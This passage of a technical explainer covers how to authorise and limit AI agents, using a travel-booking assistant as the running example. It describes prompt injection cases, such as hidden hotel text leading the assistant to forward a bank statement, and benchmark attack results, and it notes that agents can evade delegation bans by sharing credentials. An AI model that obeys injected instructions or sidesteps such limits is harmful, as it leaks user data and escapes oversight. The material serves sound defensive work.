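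Suppose Ana's employer has written a template for short trips, and Ana has filled in the two price limits. Call the template T, Ana's own authority U, the assistant service's authority S and the resource owners' rules R. The ceiling G is then

G = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ R

where ∩ means "only what both sets contain". For price limits, this leaves the lowest figure.

| Permission | T | U | S | R | Ceiling G |
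|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See Ana's free times | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange mail with the airline and the hotel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book one hotel | €600 | €2,000 | €1,000 | No limit | €600 |
| Book one flight | €400 | €2,000 | €1,000 | No agents | No |
| Add the trip to the team calendar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
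| Read Ana's bank letters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The assistant can't book the flight because this airline doesn't accept bookings from software agents. It can't edit the team calendar because Ana can only view it. It can't open her bank letters because the template leaves them out, even though every other party would allow access.

In Silverlock's model, the agent can ask for less than the ceiling but needs a newly authorised task to get more. Renewing the credential doesn't raise the ceiling or extend the task's maximum lifetime. An organisation writes one template for each kind of task and reuses it for every run, which keeps the number of policies manageable. In Silverlock's example, a nightly accounting agent gets ten minutes and a short list of operations: fetch one report, read two ledgers, contact vendor support in defined cases, and post one summary to a fixed channel.

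In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a similar arrangement for companies that already have access rules. They add the agent's limits on top of the existing policy, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. This helps when circumstances change during a task, because the contents of an OAuth token are fixed once it is issued. If Ana's employer withdraws her access to a folder at noon, the existing policy blocks the assistant's next request even though its token hasn't changed.

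An intersection can only remove permissions. If the template covers the whole mailbox, and Ana, the service and the mail provider don't object, the assistant gets access to all of it. The template therefore has to be narrow, and writing a narrow one for every errand is tedious.

### Deriving the grant from the task

MiniScope automates the choice of OAuth scopes. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and the user approves any that are new. A checker outside the model then blocks calls beyond the approved scopes. It also holds the user's real credentials, so the agent never has them.

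Zhu and colleagues measure the size of a set of scopes by adding up the number of calls each scope permits. The solver finds the smallest set that covers every call in the plan. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a larger set. Suppose the assistant has to look up Ana's free times and her time zone. Scope A permits the first call and two others, scope B permits the second call and three others, and scope C permits five calls, including both that the assistant needs. The narrowest choices are A and B, which total seven, but C alone totals five. Overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, an application can get permission for 24 of the 37 calls in more than one way.

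Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 calls when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. The requested scopes let it change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only read access. These were ordinary products from large companies, so it seems unwise to leave the choice of scopes to a connector's developer.

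Sometimes, though, no smallest grant exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. A task that reads project details in Google's BigQuery database service can use either of two scopes. One permits 286 calls across 10 services, including calls that change BigQuery data, while the other is read-only but permits 565 calls across 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which is safer depends on whether the user worries more about damage or about snooping. MiniScope's count would favour the first scope, which can change data.

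Xu found no unique smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, and for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so rates in real use could be quite different. Six frontier models, choosing from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants, picked a minimal one 99% of the time. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu advises showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right for the few cases where the difference is large.

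A more basic limitation, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within an approved scope. Once Ana has let the assistant read and send mail, the hotel's white text can still get it to forward her bank statement, because forwarding requires no new scope.

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), checks the arguments of the agent's tool calls. A language model writes rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them. The model sees only the user's request and other material the developer trusts, such as the date, folder names and the user's known email addresses. It never reads the text of incoming emails, so an attacker can't use an email to change the rules.

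In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated rules allow the agent to send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it to delete any mail. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, which a person can review.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 invented office tasks. On average, the agent completed 14 without any rules, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is weak evidence, and the prototype ran on Gemini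 1.5 Pro, now an old model. But *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass, reports that Google Cloud's agent platform now uses the design.

This approach struggles with Ana's trip. On 2 March nobody knows which hotel the assistant will choose, so the model can't write a rule containing the hotel's address. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that some tasks depend on information the rule-writing model isn't allowed to see.

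Zhou and Zhang suggest separating two kinds of decision. An assistant needs only reliable evidence to fill in a detail that the grant already allows for, but expanding the grant requires approval from someone with the authority to expand it. Ana's grant could permit mail to "the hotel booked for this trip", and a trusted directory could supply the address once the assistant has chosen the hotel. If the hotel then emails the assistant asking it to copy in a second address, doing so would expand the grant, which the hotel has no authority to approve.

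### A less intrusive plan

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang object that even a perfect solver will grant too much if the plan is more intrusive than it needs to be. They want the agent to look first for a plan that fits the authority it already has. In their notation, it should find

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q, and A(π) is the set of permissions plan π requires. G is the set of permissions available under the grant, which for Ana is the ceiling in the last column of the table. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

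In the first plan for finding a hotel, the assistant reads public web pages, checks Ana's free times and books a room, all of which G includes. In the second, it also uploads her dates and budget to an online comparison service. G doesn't include sharing that information, so the second plan fails the condition. If the assistant proposed only the second plan, a system could calculate exactly what that plan needs and ask Ana to approve it, but she wouldn't know the first plan existed.

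No plan in which the assistant books the flight satisfies the condition, because the airline refuses agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system whose search finds no suitable plan can propose a specific change to the grant, settle for a reduced result, or ask the user to clarify. A bigger grant from Ana wouldn't change the airline's rules, so the sensible choice is the reduced result, in which the assistant picks a flight under €400 and Ana books it herself.

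The agent may need to look around before it can tell which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited search first and asking for anything more afterwards. Plans can also be hard to compare, as Xu found with grants. If one plan reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company, somebody has to decide whether the sensitivity of the files matters more than where they go.

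### How limits get lost in translation

A good grant can still fail because several systems have to carry it out. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but when the system issues a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and accepts a message to Bob that the user never allowed, even though no component has broken its own rules.

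Their condition for avoiding this is

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and ⟦P⟧ is everything it permits. M(P) stands for the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and E(M(P)) for everything those controls allow to happen. The function α translates those effects into the policy's own terms, so that the two sides are comparable. For the summary S, the right side contains one item:

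⟦P⟧ = {(send, S, Alice)}

With a general permission to send mail, the left side contains that item and many others, such as (send, S, Bob) and (send, bank statement, stranger). The left side is therefore not contained in the right, and the condition fails before anyone has sent a message. An implementation that blocked some permitted messages would satisfy the condition but would be less useful.

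To fix this, either the mail service or a component that handles the request first has to check the recipient and the content. Gmail has no scope for a single recipient, so Ana needs the separate component.

Both kinds of check depend on an accurate account of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. Suppose a developer updates a mail tool to send every draft to an outside spelling service. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, but using it now discloses Ana's messages to another company. The system should check whether her grant allows that.

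To enforce a limit on quantity, the system has to keep count of what the agent has already done as well as check each request. Two €500 hotel bookings would each pass a €600 limit, even though Ana allowed only one. The assistant could book twice by accident if the first request times out and it tries again without knowing that the hotel had accepted it. If several agents share the grant, the count has to cover all of them.

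### Asking for more access through MCP

An agent may find halfway through a task that its access is too narrow. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a procedure for this called step-up authorisation. *Authorization*, part of the protocol's July 2026 revision, describes it in detail.

Suppose the assistant's token lets it read mail but not send it. When it tries to send a message, the MCP server, the program that offers the mail tools, refuses with the error "insufficient_scope" and names the required scope. The assistant's software then requests a new token that covers both reading and sending mail. If the authorisation server prompts Ana for approval, she gives it, and the software tries to send the message again. The software should stop retrying after a few attempts.

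Step-up authorisation existed before the July revision. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the revision mostly clarified existing practice, including that software should keep the scopes it had previously requested. Keeping them is convenient, but access then grows as the task goes on. By the time the assistant writes to the hotel, it no longer needs Ana's calendar, yet the new token still includes it. Silverlock adds the missing safeguard by requiring step-up requests to stay within the ceiling fixed at the start.

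Much of this is optional:

| Part of MCP | Status |
|---|---|
| Authorisation as a whole | Optional |
| Server names the missing scope when it refuses a request | Recommended |
| Software acting for a user tries step-up authorisation | Recommended |
| Server accepts only tokens issued for it | Required if the server uses MCP authorisation |
| Server recognises that a broad scope includes narrower ones | Required if the server uses MCP authorisation |
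| Central control by an employer | Optional extension |

A buyer therefore can't tell from "This tool supports MCP" whether the tool limits access. Under the Model Context Protocol, if the server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the software's first request for access should include every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only basic scopes, but a careless developer could put every scope on it.

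Normally each employee connects each MCP server separately. With the employer's extension, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the company's identity provider, the system staff already use to log in, controls which servers they may use and under what conditions. Ana's employer could approve the travel server for everyone from one console, and remove a departing employee's access to every server at once.

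Central control saves a lot of work, but it applies to whole servers. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation rules don't cover individual tools or their arguments. The €600 limit and the hotel's address still have to go into the software that runs the agent or into the tool server, where code can check each request against them.

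## Passing authority between agents and taking it back

The airline in Ana's plan refuses software agents, but other airlines accept them. Suppose Ana lets her assistant hire a flight agent, run by a travel company, to book a ticket with one of those airlines for up to €400. The flight agent doesn't handle cards, so it calls a payment agent run by a third company. By the time anyone charges Ana's card, her authority has passed through three agents, and she has dealt with only one of them.

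She could forbid the assistant to delegate to other agents. Bucci and colleagues call such bans an anti-pattern because an agent can easily get around them. It can share its own credential, which usually gives the helper more access than it needs, or relay the helper's requests as its own. Either way, the log shows only the assistant. Bucci and colleagues prefer to allow delegation, provided that each step passes on no more authority than the delegator has, appears separately in the log and can be revoked separately.

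### Recording the chain

*RFC 8693*, the OAuth Token Exchange standard (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), defines how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one. When the assistant calls the flight agent, the flight agent sends an authorisation server the assistant's token, a token that proves its own identity, and the name of the service it wants to call next. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one, in which Ana is still the subject and an "act" (actor) claim identifies the flight agent. The payment agent then exchanges the token it receives in the same way.

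| Request | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to flight agent | Ana | Assistant | None |
| Flight agent to payment agent | Ana | Flight agent | Assistant |
| Payment agent to card company | Ana | Payment agent | Flight agent, assistant |

In the last token, each earlier actor sits inside the one that followed it:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "card-company",
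  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "flight-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "trip-assistant-run-4471" }
    }
  }
}
```

If the flight agent leaves out the token that proves its own identity, the exchange produces impersonation instead, and the chain loses a name.

Suppose the payment agent charges €900. The token permits "pay", Ana is the subject and all three names are correct, so the card company accepts the charge. The chain shows who held the authority, but not how much each of them was allowed to pass on. The standard also requires the card company to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the card company can't use what it knows about the flight agent as a reason to refuse a payment.

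Any limit therefore has to be in the main fields, and the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. A careless request can also cover more than the developer intended, because each requested scope applies at every requested destination. An agent that requests "search" and "pay" at both the airline and the card company is asking for all four combinations. Another claim, "may_act", can name who may become the next actor, but it doesn't limit what that actor may do.

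### Credentials that only get narrower

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. Holders narrow a macaroon by adding conditions, called "caveats". The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can reproduce the code from the message, but it is infeasible to work out the key from the code.

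Suppose the card company issues a macaroon for Ana's travel account. It picks a secret root key K and an identifier n, and computes the first code, s₀ = HMAC(K, n). Each code becomes the key for the next one.

| Who adds the caveat | Caveat | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Card company, on Ana's instructions | c₁: at most €400 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Assistant, for the flight agent | c₂: pay only an airline | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
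| Flight agent, for the payment agent | c₃: before 14:10 today | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

The payment agent receives the identifier, the three caveats in readable form and only the last code, s₃. When it tries to pay, the card company starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that all three caveats hold for this payment.

To pay at 14:30, the payment agent would have to delete c₃. But then the card company's calculation would end at s₂, which the payment agent never received and can't derive from s₃. Changing €400 to €900 in c₁ would change every later code. Adding a fourth caveat that says "at most €900" achieves nothing, because every caveat has to hold. López-Alt (2013) studied the design formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, proved three versions of it secure.

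The guarantee has limits. The flight agent still has s₂, so it can pay after 14:10 itself or give s₂ to the payment agent. A macaroon is a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy unless a caveat ties it to something the thief lacks. Only the card company can check this kind of macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could forge one. A public-key version avoids that. As with the template for Ana's trip, a macaroon that starts out too broad stays too broad unless somebody adds a caveat.

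### The June 2026 draft

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF from engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes making narrowing part of ordinary OAuth tokens. It keeps the "act" claim and adds a second claim containing one record for each hop. Each record names who delegated to whom and when, and can include the scope, a detailed policy and a plain-language summary. The authorisation server signs every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a hacked server can't invent a hop and an agent can't deny one.

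The server must refuse a hop whose scope is broader than the delegator's. The service that finally receives the token checks the signatures and confirms that the recipient of each hop is the delegator in the next and that the scope never grew. The server can also require Ana's consent, for example when an agent is new to her or the operation is risky. The recommended maximum is five hops, partly because five records can add as much as 5 KB to a token, and many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers.

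Comparing two policies written as code can be intractable, even though comparing two lists of scopes is easy. The draft therefore lets the receiving service accept the server's signature as evidence that the policies have been compared. The draft's own example shows why this is risky. The first agent passes on a policy that allows only cart operations, and the second passes on a policy that allows a stock check on one item. As code, the second policy isn't contained in the first, so a strict checker would reject the example.

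This is an early proposal. IETF drafts last six months at most, and this one lapses on 8 December 2026 unless its authors renew it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a rival draft published in the same month, defines six formats that differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. For now, a developer can't assume that another company's agent supports either draft.

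### Two valid €400 allowances

Ana can end up overspending even when every agent in a chain passes on no more authority than it received. Suppose the assistant hires two flight agents to search different airlines at the same time, and gives each an allowance for one flight up to €400. Each allowance is within Ana's grant. Both agents book a €400 seat, so Ana has two flights and has spent €800. The caveat "at most €400" limits each copy of the credential, but Ana meant it to limit the total.

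A shared running total doesn't solve this if agents check it first and update it later:

| Time | First flight agent | Second flight agent | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Reads €0, so €400 looks fine | | €0 |
| 14:00:01 | | Reads €0, so €400 looks fine | €0 |
| 14:00:02 | Pays €400 | | €400 |
| 14:00:03 | | Pays €400 | €800 |

Zhou and Zhang point out a similar condition in Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets across a session. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time.

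The assistant could split the money in advance, giving each agent €200. That would work for taxi fares, but neither agent could then buy the flight. The more general repair takes five steps:

1. Keep one ledger for the whole grant, outside all the agents. It records the limit L, the amount spent S, the amount reserved R and the number of flights still allowed.
2. Check and reserve in one indivisible step. For a request of amount a, the ledger tests whether S + R + a ≤ L and whether a flight is still allowed. If both are true, it adds a to R and uses up the flight before it considers any other request. The first agent's request gives 0 + 0 + 400, which fits. The second gives 0 + 400 + 400, so the ledger refuses it before the agent contacts the airline.
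3. Give the purchase a stable identifier before the first attempt. If the connection fails, the agent retries with the same identifier, and the ledger and the airline return the first result instead of starting a second purchase. They should reject an old identifier that arrives with a different flight or price.
4. Send the booking to the airline.
5. Settle or release the reservation. If the airline confirms a final price of €385, the ledger moves €385 from R to S and frees the other €15. If the airline definitely refused, the ledger frees the whole €400 and restores the flight, so the second agent can try. If there is no answer, the reservation stays.

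A reservation can safely expire on a timer only if the agent hasn't sent the booking and the ledger blocks it from doing so afterwards. Expiry stops a crashed agent from tying up Ana's money. But if the booking has been sent and the airline is just slow, the timer frees the €400, the second agent spends it, and the first booking then goes through. Step 3 also depends on the airline recognizing identifiers. If it ignores them, the agent has to find out whether the first attempt succeeded before trying again.

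The ledger makes macaroons less convenient, since every purchase now requires a call to one central service. But the two can work together, because a macaroon can have a "third-party" caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues suggest such caveats for audits and abuse checks. The assistant could add one that requires the ledger's proof of a reservation for this particular purchase, and the card company would refuse a payment without it.

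### Revoking before, during and after a purchase

Suppose Ana's meeting is cancelled at 14:00 and she revokes permission to buy the flight. The result depends on how far the purchase has got.

Revocation can stop the booking if nobody has sent it yet and the news arrives in time. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling the assistant's token may not cancel the payment agent's. Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose invalidating every downstream token as well. To detect the change, services would need at least one of three things: tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, a check with the issuing server before each use, or notifications of revocations. If they relied only on short-lived tokens, a 15-minute token issued at 13:59 could still be used to buy a ticket at 14:13.

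*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revoking delegations between agents, suggests planning for this delay by calculating how many requests can slip through. The number is v(TTL + δ), where v is the number of requests per minute, TTL is how long services keep relying on old information and δ is how long news of the revocation takes to arrive. At two requests a minute, with a TTL of 15 minutes and a δ of one minute, that is 32 requests. If Ana's revocation also goes straight to the ledger, the ledger can refuse new reservations immediately, so an unexpired token can't be used to buy anything. The system also has to keep a record of revoked delegations, but Bucci and colleagues note that it can delete each record once the delegation would have expired anyway.

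If the booking has gone out and no answer has come back, revocation can't recall it. The flight agent should stop retrying, because a retry could create the booking if the first message never arrived. The ledger keeps the €400 reserved while an agent asks the airline about that identifier. At least one agent therefore needs to keep permission to look up the booking and, ideally, to cancel it. Otherwise, Ana couldn't learn through her agents whether she had bought a ticket. The assistant also has to tell its helpers to stop, because a delegated agent can carry on after the agent that hired it has changed its plan, as Zhou and Zhang warn.

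Once the airline has confirmed the ticket, revocation affects only future requests. Cancelling the ticket is a new operation that needs its own permission and may incur a fee, and the €400 should remain in the ledger as spent until a refund arrives. Information is harder to get back than money. If the flight agent sent Ana's passport number to the airline or kept a copy, revoking the agent's access won't erase those copies.

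### Withdrawing one link when another path remains

Ana's hotel agent might use the same payment agent as her flight agent. Suppose both have given it permission to read her billing address, but only the flight agent has given it permission to pay an airline. The flight agent now withdraws its delegation. VERA's rule for who loses authority is

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of valid delegations for one permission, and e is the withdrawn link. reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace a path back to Ana, and the backslash means "leaving out". An agent is in T, and loses the permission, only if every path from Ana to it used the withdrawn link. The payment agent keeps the billing address, because the path through the hotel agent remains, but it can no longer pay an airline. Each permission needs its own network, because otherwise the path through the hotel agent would also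 let the payment agent keep paying airlines.

Simpler rules remove either too much authority or too little. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link would also stop the hotel booking. If each company cuts off only the agents in its own system, a subcontractor at another company can keep authority it should have lost.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. They replayed 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had another valid path. Their rule kept the shared agent in all 320, while cutting off everything below the link kept it in none. The test used the rule itself to define the right answer, which makes this result less impressive. A more useful finding is that 13 of their 25 workflow set-ups contained a shared agent, although they designed the set-ups themselves and real systems may differ.

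The effects of simultaneous withdrawals need to be calculated together. If the flight agent and the hotel agent both withdraw access to the billing address, a system that checks each withdrawal separately cuts off nobody, because it treats the other path as still open. In nearly 40,000 simulated batches, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost access about 21% of the time.

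The rule assumes that any one path is enough. If Ana's employer requires approval from both the travel desk and her manager, losing either approval should end the permission. The reason for the withdrawal matters too. If an attacker has taken over the payment agent, Ana needs to revoke the agent itself, however many paths lead to it.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, combines limits on the authority agents can pass on with evidence about their behaviour. An agent that hires another may pass on only the authority the subtask requires, and never all of its own. "Meta-permissions" control which permissions it may pass on. If the flight agent is good at buying tickets but a poor judge of payment agents, an outside verifier would have to approve any transfer of authority to a payment agent.

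The rule that access lasts only while trust scores hold comes with a "circuit breaker". If an agent's reputation score suddenly drops, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, the breaker immediately invalidates active tokens along the whole chain. This is better than waiting for tokens to expire, which would let a payment agent that starts making strange charges at 14:03 continue until 14:14.

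The proposal is a framework, though, and its permission rules leave developers to set score thresholds and decide how to restore an agent after a false alarm. Taken literally, "strict subset" would also stop a flight agent whose only remaining authority is one €400 payment from passing that payment on. The IETF draft, by contrast, allows a delegated scope to equal the original. Strict subsets don't prevent the €800 mistake either, since two agents can each hold a smaller allowance and together exceed the total. The researchers want organisations to check the combined effect of many grants before deployment, but the permission rules include no ledger for tracking it afterwards.

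Agents have to pass the evidence along the chain. Ana's assistant may be unable to watch the payment agent, so the flight agent would monitor it and send back signed reports. But because the flight agent chose the payment agent, it has a reason to report favourably. The researchers propose having a trusted third party certify the flight agent's monitoring. A cautious system could also give the whole chain the trust tier of its least trusted agent.

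The circuit breaker is hardest to use safely in the middle of a purchase. If it trips before the airline responds, it could invalidate the tokens needed to find out whether Ana has a ticket. It could also stop the hotel booking, which relies on the same payment agent. The permission rules don't specify which tokens should stay valid. A developer would have to exempt a narrow permission to look up and cancel pending bookings, and give it to something other than the suspected agent.

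## Checking each action against fixed rules

A price cap or an expiry date protects Ana only if software checks what the assistant is trying to do against it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* puts this check at each tool call, because that is when the agent's plan starts to affect someone else's system. The rules are fixed in the sense that ordinary code evaluates them and always gives the same answer for the same request and facts, however persuasive the hotel's white text was.

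### One booking, step by step

Suppose the assistant has found a €540 room at the Hotel Miramar for two nights from 17 March, the dates Ana confirmed. Its model writes out a call to the booking tool. Nothing has happened yet, since a model only produces text and other software has to act on it. A careful enforcement point would handle the call like this:

1. Intercept it. The enforcement point holds the booking credential and the model doesn't, so every booking has to come this way.
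2. Resolve the target. There may be three hotels called Miramar. The enforcement point looks up the property's identifier and gets the current total from the hotel, instead of relying on the figure the model wrote.
3. Freeze the request. It writes down everything that affects the outcome, including the property, nights, total, currency and payment account, and accepts no changes after that.
4. Evaluate the rules against the frozen request, and reserve the money in the ledger.
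5. Execute the frozen request. The hotel receives exactly what the enforcement point checked.
6. Record the decision, the reason and the result.

The core steps, 3 to 5, come from Silverlock. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a similar pipeline that also puts arguments into a standard format at the start, so that "€600" and "600.00 EUR" are treated as the same amount, and checks the tool's output at the end.

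If a developer leaves out step 1, the assistant might run a script that logs in to the hotel's website with a saved password, and no rule would apply. Without step 2, the rules may allow access to a name that points to something unexpected. For instance, notes.txt can be a link that someone redirects to a password file after the check. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation still reaches that object.

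Leaving out step 3 creates a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. If other software can still edit the call after the enforcement point approves the €540 booking, it could add a third night. The hotel would then charge €810, while the log would show an approved booking for €540. A DPoP proof wouldn't expose the change because it doesn't cover the request body. One small drawback of freezing is that if the hotel raises its price to €560 in the meantime, the enforcement point has to start again from step 2, even though €560 is still under Ana's cap.

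In a Google demonstration described in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, a customer with a $149 order tells an AI support agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the model compares each call the agent makes with fixed transaction limits and blocks the refund. The agent also signs every change it makes to the database. If an attacker later changes a recorded refund from $149 to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert.

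### Three rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed at Amazon. Here are three rules for Ana's trip:

```
// Rule 1: one room, for the agreed nights, up to €600
permit (
  principal == Agent::"trip-assistant",
  action == Action::"bookRoom",
  resource
)
when {
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.totalCents <= 60000 &&
  context.checkIn == "2026-03-17" &&
  context.nights == 2 &&
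  context.roomsAlreadyBooked == 0
};

// Rule 2: mail only to the airline and the hotel
permit (
  principal == Agent::"trip-assistant",
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource == Mailbox::"ana"
)
when {
  ["help@airline.example", "desk@miramar.example"]
    .containsAll(context.recipients)
};

// Rule 3: nothing at all with bank letters
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"trip-assistant",
  action,
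  resource in Folder::"bank-letters"
);
```

The first part of each Cedar rule names who is acting, the action and its object. The "when" part adds conditions on the details of the request, which are called the context. *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that when AWS, Amazon's cloud division, applies these rules to agents, the context contains the arguments of the tool call, so a rule can test them.

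| Request | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Book the €540 room for the agreed nights | Rule 1 | Allow |
| Book a second room for €50 | None | Deny |
| Book the €590 room for the wrong week | None | Deny |
| Send a message to the attacker's address | None | Deny |
| Open a bank letter | Rule 3 | Deny |

The three requests in the middle fail because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so nobody had to foresee the attacker's address and list it as forbidden.

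Rule 3 looks unnecessary, since no rule permits the assistant to open bank letters anyway. It becomes useful when somebody adds another rule. Suppose Ana's employer later permits all assistants to search all staff mail. A request to open a bank letter now matches one "permit" and one "forbid", and in Cedar a single matching "forbid" wins against any number of "permits":

allow(r) ⇔ (at least one permit matches r) and (no forbid matches r)

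Prohibitions override permissions, so Ana's prohibition holds whatever permissions her employer adds. If permissions could override prohibitions, anyone adding a "permit" would have to check it against every existing prohibition. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove all three properties for Cedar's decision procedure. However, an overly broad "forbid" blocks legitimate work until someone edits it.

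The proof covers how Cedar combines rules, but not whether the facts it receives are true. The ledger has to supply the number of rooms already booked, because a model that could fill in that field could always write zero. A missing fact can also cause an error in a rule, and Cedar then skips that rule and reports the error alongside its decision. Skipping a "permit" can only block an action, but skipping a "forbid" can let one through. The enforcement point should therefore reject incomplete requests before sending them to Cedar, or treat any error as a denial.

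### Where to put the check

| Place | What it can see | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The tool, its arguments and the task | Scripts and built-in tools that don't pass through the check |
| Tool server | The full request and the service's own records | Anything the agent does through another server |
| Browser | Pages, clicks and web requests | Other programs; purchases it doesn't recognise as purchases |
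| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | Misuse of a permitted program, such as mail to the wrong person |
| Network | Destination and amount of traffic | Harmful content sent to a permitted destination |

A check close to the agent's tools has more information about what an action means, but a check lower in the system covers more of the routes the agent could use to act. Sharma and Shah note that an operating system decides based on the privileges of a user or program, without information about what the agent is trying to do or for whom. It could detect that the mail program is running, but not that the message is going to a stranger. A check in the browser falls between these two levels. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's web requests, but someone first has to work out which requests on each site amount to a purchase.

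Silverlock recommends checking in both the agent software and the network, because they fail in different ways. If an attacker exploits a bug in the agent software, the network still checks the request against its list of allowed destinations. A mistake in the network settings shouldn't give the agent any new tools. Both checks get the task's rules from the same source, so both have to refuse requests if that source becomes unavailable. The network can't check Ana's €600 cap, since it may see only an encrypted connection to the hotel.

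### Progent's rules that change with the task

The Cedar rules above contain the hotel's address, which nobody knew on 2 March. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles details that emerge later by letting a language model propose new rules during the task and using a solver to limit what the model can change. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, with conditions on the arguments and a fallback for blocked calls. The checker tests "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

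The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. After a tool returns something, it may propose a new set. Let A(P) be all the calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) all those that the proposed rules P′ allow. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, Progent applies them automatically. If they allow even one other call, they need approval. Suppose the first rules let the assistant write to any hotel in a trusted directory. Once it has chosen the Miramar, Progent can narrow the rule to that one address without asking. If the white text leads the model to propose the attacker's address, the solver detects that the new rule expands the permissions, so the change needs approval.

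Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in tool outputs. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to legitimate ones.

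These results are a weaker test of the solver than they seem. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so an attack could succeed whenever it fooled the rule-writing model. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which on its own cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few of them to review.

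Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the task's authority. For example, if text on a hotel's web page manipulates the assistant into choosing that hotel's overpriced €599 room, the choice still satisfies every rule.

### Results from 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones resist the standard attacks better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks on two current models and recorded no successful attacks, even without a defence. The models still made some calls that the attacker wanted, and a list of known payees blocked seven of them. The test used only 20 task-attack pairs per condition and one well-known style of attack, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

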